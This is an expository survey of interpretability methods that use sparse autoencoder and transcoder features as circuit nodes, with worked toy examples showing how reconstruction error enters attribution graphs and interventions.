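# Sparse dictionary features instead of neurons as circuit nodes, and the problem of reconstruction error

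## Neurons, superposition and learned dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often explain a network's behavior on a task with a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show which parts influence which others. For language models, the two main fine-grained options for nodes are neurons, which are part of the network's architecture, and features, which are directions that a second, separately trained network extracts from the first network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that most circuit work has used either features or coarse parts such as whole attention heads, because researchers believed neurons were uninterpretable.

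### Where the neurons sit

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. Every token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two additions at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

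$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The attention heads, indexed by $h$, bring in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one logit per vocabulary entry, a score that determines how likely that token is to come next.

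Inside the MLP, a matrix projects the input up to a longer vector. A nonlinear function then acts on each coordinate separately, and a second matrix, the down projection, maps the result back to $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. A neuron is one coordinate of the longer vector after the nonlinearity. A coordinate of an MLP output, an attention output or the residual stream is an output coordinate, not a neuron.

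*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes neurons from other coordinates with a thought experiment on word embeddings. If you apply an invertible matrix to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate has changed. Nothing in the architecture singles out those coordinates, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. In an MLP, the nonlinearity removes this freedom to change coordinates because it acts on each neuron separately. The paper calls the result a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for directions in such a basis. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" more loosely, for any direction aligned with a coordinate axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, and its comparison of features with neurons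 is a comparison with output coordinates.

### What a circuit can express

Subject-verb agreement is a standard test case. Given "The athlete that the managers like", a model should continue with "does" rather than "do". The experimenter picks a task metric $m$, here the logit of "does" minus the logit of "do", and looks for the few nodes that account for its value. A node is usually one unit at one token position, and an edge records one node's causal influence on another.

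Such a graph can be no more specific than its nodes. If a node is an entire attention head, the graph shows only that the head matters, and the head may do dozens of other things on other inputs. If a node is a unit that responds to both plural subjects and legal citations, the label "plural subject" is wrong on part of the data, and switching the unit off to change the grammar also disrupts how the model processes citations.

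These mixed units are common, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The observation is older than language-model circuits. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces it back to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. The post also cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

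### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a network would mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. According to this hypothesis, the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

A constructed example shows the mechanics. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and needs three concepts, A, B and C, with directions

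$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad C = (0, 1).$$

If the concepts are present with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, the activation is $(a + 0.6b,\; 0.8b + c)$. The first coordinate responds to A and B, and the second to B and C, so neither can be labeled with a single concept, and B has no coordinate of its own. Because of interference, the obvious measure of A, projecting the activation onto A's direction, gives 0.6 when only B is present at strength 1. The activation in that case, $(0.6, 0.8)$, could also come from A at 0.6 together with C at 0.8.

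Sparsity makes the scheme workable. If each concept is rarely present, an activation pattern is much more likely to come from one concept than from two at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when the features were rare.

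Recovering the features also needs a nonlinear step. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two on-off features, each present independently with probability $p$, share one number $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, with an error only when both features are present. This recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

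Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie on perpendicular axes, rotating their directions by 45 degrees makes both coordinates respond to both concepts, although the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues argue that the training objective can favour a mixed neuron even without overlapping directions. With a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token, the model's loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$ if the neuron fires for one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it fires for two. Polysemantic neurons are a good reason to distrust neuron labels, but weaker evidence that a larger set of clean directions exists.

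### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, finding those directions is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning. A dictionary is a learned set of directions, more numerous than the dimensions of the space, of which a few combine to approximate any one activation. Yun and colleagues had applied the idea to a language model's residual stream in 2021, and Sharkey and colleagues had tried learning the dictionary with a simple neural network. Two papers in the autumn of 2023 turned this into a standard method. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on output coordinates, in the residual streams of two small Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues decomposed neurons, the 512 in the MLP of a one-layer transformer. They preferred an autoencoder to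 stronger iterative algorithms partly because it could handle 8 billion training activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover directions that the model itself cannot use.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which adds the features back up:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

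Here $x$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation on this input, and $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the version of 2023, $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

the squared error plus a penalty on total feature activation (an L1 penalty). A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The vector left over, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error.

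For the three concepts above one can write an encoder by hand:

$$f_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.75x_2), \quad f_B = \text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2 - 4), \quad f_C = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac43 x_1).$$

With the three true directions as decoder, the encoder gives an exact reconstruction whenever only one concept is present, at strength 1. If B is instead present at 0.9, then $x = (0.54, 0.72)$. The encoder gives $f_B = 0.5$ and zero for the others, so the reconstruction is $(0.3, 0.4)$ and the error is $(0.24, 0.32)$. This error occurs even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction, because the bias of $-4$ that keeps $f_B$ at zero when only A or C is present also lowers $f_B$ below B's true strength.

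Later designs change how the encoder selects features. The TopK rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. This fixes the number of active features directly and removes the need for the L1 penalty, which has the drawback of pushing every positive activation toward zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU to SAEs. This function passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and outputs zero otherwise. In the toy example, $f_B$ could then be $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ with a threshold of 0.8. At strength 0.9, the value 0.9 passes unchanged and the error vanishes.

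### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one place in the network, but a circuit must also explain how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through the MLP's neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues observe that an SAE feature is typically a dense combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the influence of one feature on the next changes from input to input.

A transcoder addresses this by imitating the MLP's computation. It has the same encoder-decoder form, but it takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output:

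$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with training loss $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons, and the reconstruction error is now the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to predict.

A per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, adopted for their circuit work at Anthropic, drops that restriction. Its features at layer $\ell$ take their input from the residual stream there, $a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$, and contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. The prediction for layer $\ell$ is thus a sum over all layers up to it:

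$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The purpose of sharing features across layers is to use fewer of them. A concept that persists through ten layers may need a separate feature in each of ten per-layer dictionaries, but a single cross-layer feature can represent it in all ten layers.

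### Measuring dictionaries and circuits

Two numbers describe a dictionary. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error relative to the variance of the thing reconstructed, and L0 is the average number of features active per token:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}, \qquad L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\{i : f_i(x) > 0\}\big|.$$

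For a transcoder, $x$ is the MLP output and $\hat{x}$ is the transcoder's prediction of it. Lowering L0 tends to raise FVU, so an FVU reported without its L0 is hard to interpret.

A low FVU also does not guarantee that the active features are the right ones. Suppose A and C are both present at strength 1 in the toy example, so that $x = (1, 1)$. The JumpReLU version gives $f_A = 0.25$, $f_B = 1.4$ and $f_C = 0$. The squared error of the reconstruction, $(1.09, 1.12)$, is only about 1% of the activation's squared length, but B has by far the largest feature activation even though it is absent.

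The measures for circuits rest on mean ablation, which replaces a node's value by its average over a dataset, so that the node no longer carries information about the particular input. (Setting the value to zero is simpler, but can put the network in a state it never meets in normal use.) Write $m(C)$ for the average task metric when every node outside circuit $C$ is mean-ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$ for its average when the nodes of $C$ are mean-ablated instead, $m(M)$ for the intact model and $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues after them, then compute

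$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{circuit completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and circuit completeness 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. For example, if the logit difference is 5 for the intact model, 1 for the fully ablated model, 4 for the circuit alone, and 1.4 for the model without the circuit, then faithfulness is $3/4$ and circuit completeness is $0.4/4 = 0.1$. Both measures are needed because networks can be redundant. A circuit may reproduce the behaviour by itself even though the nodes outside it could produce it too.

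### Two claims and two costs

Marks and colleagues claim that feature circuits are more interpretable than neuron circuits and, separately, that they are more concise. "More interpretable" means that a person (or a language model acting as a rater) can describe what a feature responds to more accurately than what a neuron responds to. "More concise" means that a feature circuit needs fewer nodes than a neuron circuit to reach the same faithfulness.

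Either claim could hold without the other. A graph with each whole MLP layer as a node would be tiny but explain almost nothing. A graph built from very narrow features might have an excellent label for every node but need hundreds of nodes for a simple behaviour. The size claim also depends on what the features are compared with. Arora and colleagues dispute it partly because, they argue, earlier work compared features with output coordinates, and actual neurons do far better. Ameisen and colleagues say that one could run most of their tracing method on neurons and still learn something useful, but that cross-layer transcoders improve the graphs enough to justify training them.

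Apart from the compute they require, one drawback of features is that they leave part of a layer's hidden state unexplained, whereas the layer's neuron activations are the whole hidden state. Marks and colleagues reported that their SAEs missed between 1 and 15% of the variance. They kept the missing part in their graphs as error nodes, which have an effect but no label.

The other disadvantage is that the set of possible nodes depends on how researchers train the dictionary. They choose its width, sparsity setting and training data, and Shi and colleagues stress that the chosen width is not an estimate of how many concepts the model represents. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features to the same 512 neurons. A wider dictionary can split a feature into several narrower ones, or let a narrow feature take over cases that a general one should cover. Two groups tracing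 the same behaviour in the same model therefore start from different lists of candidate nodes if their dictionaries differ in width, whereas they would start from the same list if they used neurons.

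## How a feature graph is built and where the error enters

Unlike neurons, the features of an SAE or a transcoder are not part of a language model's own computation, so researchers have to rewrite that computation to include them before using them as circuit nodes. Marks and colleagues split activations into SAE features and an error, then estimate effects with gradients. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders and freeze the other nonlinear steps, so that features affect one another linearly. Both kinds of graph include the reconstruction error as a node, but its connections differ between the two.

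### Splitting an activation into features and error

For an activation vector $x$, Marks and colleagues write

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a bias and $\epsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error. The equation holds for any dictionary, however bad, because the error is by definition whatever the features and the bias leave over.

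They apply this to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, using dictionaries that have 64 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions. As the model runs, they replace each vector with the right-hand side of the equation. This doesn't change the vector's value, but it lets the software compute gradients for $f_i$ and $\epsilon$ separately. Each feature at each token position becomes a node, and so does each error.

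The directions $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier toy example show what the error can do. Suppose the activation is $x = (2, 1)$, the bias is zero, and an encoder gives A the coefficient 1.2 and B the coefficient 1.0. The reconstruction is then $(1.8, 0.8)$ and the error is $(0.2, 0.2)$. Let the metric be $m = x_1 + 2x_2$, which equals 4. It splits into three contributions:

$$\underbrace{1.2 \times 1}_{A} + \underbrace{1.0 \times (0.6 + 1.6)}_{B} + \underbrace{0.2 + 0.4}_{\text{error}} = 1.2 + 2.2 + 0.6 = 4.$$

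The error has $0.08/5 = 1.6\%$ of the activation's squared length but contributes $0.6/4 = 15\%$ of the metric. Most of the gap comes from the squaring, since the error's length is about 13% of the activation's. The rest comes from direction, since the error lies closer than the activation does to $(1, 2)$, the direction the metric measures. An error of $(0.2, -0.1)$ would contribute nothing. A low FVU therefore puts no useful limit on the error's share of a particular behaviour.

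That share can be far larger than 15%. If the metric for the same activation is $m' = x_1 - 2x_2$, its true value is 0, meaning that the model scores the two outputs being compared equally. The features contribute $1.2 - 1.0 = 0.2$ and the error contributes $-0.2$. Without the error, the graph would wrongly show a difference of 0.2 between the outputs.

The error has to be a node because later layers take the whole activation as input. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 3.6)$ and its value in the original model is 0.4. If it receives only the reconstruction, its value is $\text{ReLU}(3.4 - 3.6) = 0$. A graph without the error would then describe a different network, in which this neuron is off.

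The difference between a vector and its reconstruction is large enough to affect the model's predictions. When Marks and colleagues replaced one vector at a time with its reconstruction, the model's next-token loss rose by 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs, and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream. A graph with no error nodes would make all of these replacements at once.

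### Estimating the effect of each node

Marks and colleagues mostly work with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input), with the metric $m = \log P(\text{"are"}) - \log P(\text{"is"})$. The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in the metric when the model runs on the clean input but $a$ takes the value it has on the patch input:

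$$\text{IE}(m; a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The expression $\text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})$ means that the experimenter sets $a$ to $a_{\text{patch}}$ by hand. Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. In *circuit-tracer*, their paper on the open-source library of that name, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) write that this takes a lot of compute even for small models.

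Attribution patching replaces the exact calculation with a straight-line approximation:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as $a$ moves away from its clean value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every node in the model. For an error node, the gradient and the difference are both vectors, and their dot product is a single number.

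The approximation fails when the slope changes along the way. Suppose the metric is $\text{ReLU}(a - 1.1)$, with $a = 0$ on the clean input and $a = 2$ on the patch input. The true effect is 0.9, but the slope at $a = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching gives zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \{0, \tfrac1N, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\}.$$

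With $N = 10$, which is what Marks and colleagues use, the points in the example are 2, 1.8, 1.6 and so on down to 0.2. The slope is 1 at five of them, so the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, close to 0.9. (Their paper prints the formula without the factor $1/N$, which would give 10 here. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe a version of the method as an average.)

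Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients were more accurate. Integrated gradients take more computation because nodes that lie downstream of one another need separate calculations, so the extra computation grows with the depth of the model as well as with $N$.

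The choice of inputs also affects what an error node's score means. With a pair of inputs, the score reflects only how the error differs between them. If the error is the same vector for "The teacher" and "The teachers", its indirect effect is zero, even if it contributes 15% of the metric on both. With only one input, Marks and colleagues set the node to zero instead of a patch value. In the toy example, this gives the error an indirect effect of $-0.6$, its entire contribution with the sign reversed.

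They then average the effects over many examples and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value. If all sentences follow the same template, the same feature at the subject and at the verb counts as two nodes. If they don't, each feature's effects are first added up over all positions, so the feature appears in the graph only once.

### Edges, including edges into the error

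An edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$ gets a score of the same kind:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(m; u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}}).$$

From right to left, the factors are the change in $u$ between the two inputs, the rate at which $d$ responds to $u$, and the rate at which the metric responds to $d$. If these are 2, 0.5 and 0.3, the edge's effect is their product, 0.3. A second threshold, $T_E$, removes weak edges.

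Edges between residual-stream features in adjacent layers need a correction. The earlier feature can influence the later one directly, but also through the attention and MLP nodes between them, which have edges of their own. To avoid counting the indirect routes twice, Marks and colleagues replace $\nabla_u d$ with $\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d\, \nabla_u k$, where $k$ runs over the nodes in between.

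One backward pass from an error node is enough to score all the edges into it, because the edge score depends only on the product of the first two factors, not on each separately. Computing how each of the error's $d_{\text{model}}$ coordinates depends on the earlier nodes would take $d_{\text{model}}$ passes. Marks and colleagues instead take the dot product of the error and its gradient, treating the gradient as a constant, and run a backward pass from the resulting number. In the toy example, the gradient is $(1, 2)$ and the error is $(0.2, 0.2)$, so the number is 0.6. The pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every earlier node.

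Error nodes in these graphs can therefore have incoming edges, as the paper's appendix confirms. A researcher can see which earlier features influence an error and by how much, but the error still has no label.

### Why SAE features do not trace cleanly through an MLP

All of these edge scores depend on gradients taken at one particular input, and the gradient through an MLP varies from input to input. Let $z$ be the activation of an SAE feature before an MLP, $z'$ the activation of a feature after it, and $y$ the MLP's output. Dunefsky and colleagues write the attribution from $z$ to $z'$ as

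$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active. Suppose an MLP has the single neuron $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $x = (2, 1)$, adding a little of direction A raises the neuron's output by the same amount. At $x = (1, 2)$, the neuron is off, and adding a little of A has no effect. The feature's connection therefore has strength 1 on the first input and 0 on the second.

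Dunefsky and colleagues imagine patching on one input and finding that a pre-MLP feature for Polish surnames activates some post-MLP feature. This does not show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish-surname feature can be active when the post-MLP feature is not. Averaging over many inputs does not solve the problem, because the average does not describe the connection on any single input.

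A transcoder removes the MLP's neurons from the path. A later feature's preactivation (its value before its own nonlinearity) is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream, plus a bias. An earlier transcoder feature appears in the residual stream as its activation times its decoder vector. The contribution of feature $i$ in layer $l$ to feature $i'$ in a later layer $l'$, at the same token, is therefore

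$$\underbrace{z^{(l,i)}(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \;\; \underbrace{\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big)}_{\text{fixed after training}}.$$

If B's decoder vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the later feature's encoder vector is $(1, 2)$, the fixed part of the contribution is their dot product, 2.2. The contribution is then 2.2 when B's activation is 1.0 and 1.1 when it is 0.5. For any other input, only B's activation needs to be recomputed.

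The fixed part also lets researchers study a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token to see how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames.

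An attention head can also carry a contribution from another token position. The head multiplies the residual stream at the earlier position $s$ by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and weights the result by its attention score from $s$ to the current position $t$. The contribution to feature $i'$ is

$$\text{score}(t, s)\,\Big(\big(W_{OV}^{\top} f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\big) \cdot x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,s)}\Big).$$

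To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a late feature, keep its largest contributors, then look for the largest contributors to those, and so on. They merge the resulting paths into one graph.

A connection can have a large dot product even if the model never uses it. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer research model and checked which connected pairs were active together on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. The researchers call these interference weights. They arise because millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions must overlap. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together made more of the connections interpretable, but the result then depends heavily on the data.

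### The local replacement model

The factorization describes connections between transcoder features, and it applies to the original model only as far as the transcoders imitate the MLPs. The graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues contain no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues add them, as part of a local replacement model that they build separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and store the output of every MLP, the attention patterns (how strongly each head draws on each earlier position) and the normalization denominators (the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it).
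2. They replace every MLP with the transcoder's output and add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output as a constant.
3. They hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their stored values.

With a fixed attention pattern, each head is a linear function of the residual stream, and with a fixed denominator, so is normalization. The only nonlinear steps left are those inside the features. The graph for the prompt then has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. The edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight

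$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $c$ and $\ell$ stand for token positions and layers. The sum runs over the layers before the target's layer to which a cross-layer feature contributes. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how a vector added at the source's position reaches the target through the frozen model. It is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's frozen attention weight and fixed matrix.

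For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this form in applying the method to a Gemma model that takes images as well as text. An error $e$ has no separate activation, so its edge is $e^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown} W_{\text{enc},t}$.

Apart from constant biases, a feature's preactivation is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

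To apply this form to the toy numbers, let $(2, 1)$ be an MLP's output, A and B the decoder vectors of two transcoder features, and $(1, 2)$ the encoder vector of a later feature $t$. Then $t$ has incoming edges of 1.2 and 2.2 from the features and 0.6 from the error, which sum to its preactivation of 4. If $t$ is at a later token and the only route to it is an attention head with weight 0.5 that copies the vector unchanged, the edges halve to 0.6, 1.1 and 0.3.

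Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call such edge values exact, given the attention patterns and normalization denominators. However, the values don't exactly predict the effect of changing a feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to an image generator, states that interactions are linear only while the set of active features stays fixed. Suppose $t$ uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 3. Removing B lowers $t$'s preactivation from 4 to 1.8, below the threshold, so its activation falls from 4 to 0, even though the edge value was only 2.2.

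This linearity is an advantage over SAE features but not over neurons. If each neuron applies its nonlinearity to one weighted sum, the edges between neurons are also linear once attention and normalization are frozen. A graph with all the neurons also has no MLP error, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives it the maximum replacement score of 1.0. This score measures how much influence comes from sources other than errors.

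The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on its prompt, but this is no evidence that the transcoders are good. If every transcoder always output zero, the output would still match, because the error terms would equal the MLPs' entire outputs. The graph would then contain error nodes but no features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

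Freezing attention also leaves some mechanisms out. The graph shows what a head moves from one position to another, but not why the head attends there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the earlier "Sally" leads directly to the prediction "Sally". The graph doesn't show how the model finds the earlier "Sally", presumably by attending to the token that followed "Aunt".

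Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of each node on every other over paths of all lengths. In the toy example, the edges into $t$ become 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. When they score a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as error.

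### One node, many dimensions

The circuits of Marks and colleagues include reconstruction errors at attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues include them only at MLP outputs, because the graphs do not break attention down into features.

Both kinds of graph count an error as one node, but a feature node holds one number and an error node holds $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. In a model with $d_{\text{model}} = 512$, a graph with 90 features and 10 errors has 100 nodes, but the errors make up 5,120 of its 5,210 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that errors are too coarse for a fair comparison with neurons, and they also report results with some or all error nodes removed. Any claim about graph size depends on how a paper treats its error nodes.

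Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. An error node is a different vector for each input and may combine many unrelated things, so it has no comparable set of examples.

The two methods differ most in whether errors have incoming edges. In the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, errors have only outgoing edges, because each error is stored as a constant. The error's dependence on earlier layers runs through the original MLP's neurons, which the transcoder was meant to replace. The edges are exact within the frozen model, but tracing stops at every error. Marks and colleagues accept gradient estimates through the real MLP, so they can include incoming edges and trace a behaviour back past an error, but their edges are approximate.

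Error nodes can hide an entire mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the features behind the refusal came from. The prompt was far from normal text, and a transcoder is likely to predict the MLPs' outputs badly on such prompts.

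### Holding the error fixed or recomputing it

Anyone who changes a feature by hand has to decide whether to recompute the error or hold it fixed. In the toy example, halving B's coefficient changes the reconstruction to $(1.5, 0.4)$. Recomputing the error as the difference from the stored activation $(2, 1)$ gives $(0.5, 0.6)$, so the sum is $(2, 1)$ again and the intervention has no effect. With the error held at $(0.2, 0.2)$, the activation becomes $(1.7, 0.6)$ and the metric falls from 4 to 2.9, the drop predicted from B's contribution.

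The same cancellation would make every feature's gradient zero. Marks and colleagues prevent this by treating the error as a constant when they differentiate with respect to features at the same location. For nodes further upstream, they pass the gradient through as if the SAE were not there.

Deciding whether to keep the old error or recompute it is harder when the intervention is upstream. Suppose a change in an earlier layer halves the activation, from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, and the encoder's coefficients halve with it. The reconstruction is then $(0.9, 0.4)$. Adding the old error gives $(1.1, 0.6)$ and a metric of 2.3, whereas the original model's metric is 2. A recomputed error of $(0.1, 0.1)$ would give the correct metric. This would be true with any dictionary, because recomputing the error means running the original computation again.

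An intervention therefore tests the features only if the error is held fixed rather than recomputed. In the example, the features account for 1.7 of the true drop of 2, so the remaining 0.3 went through the error. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues hold errors constant when they measure mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely the replacement model's response to changes matches the original's. The two models necessarily agree when nothing is changed, and they found that after a change, the agreement worsens over successive layers.

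Interventions in the original model involve a similar choice. In what Ameisen and colleagues call constrained patching, the experimenter changes a feature's contribution to the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers and holds those outputs at values computed in advance. After the range, the original MLPs run normally on the changed activations, which has the same effect as recomputing the error. Iterative patching also recalculates the features inside the range. This captures knock-on effects there, but errors can build up because each step encodes and decodes the activation again. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in their library, with constrained patching as an option.

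Their library also offers direct-effects patching, which changes chosen features while freezing all the others. Hanna and Ameisen used this kind of intervention to separate direct effects from indirect ones. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model continues with "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant". These features might promote "an" directly, or they might first activate other features that promote it. Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features, and their counterparts on similar prompts, with and without freezing the other features. The effect on the article was much weaker with freezing, which means that much of the influence was indirect.

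## Ratings of single neurons and single features

Researchers don't need to build a graph to test whether features are easier to interpret than neurons. They take one unit at a time, collect text on which it is active, and rate how well a short description fits. People did the rating in the first studies, but language models now do most of it.

### Human ratings

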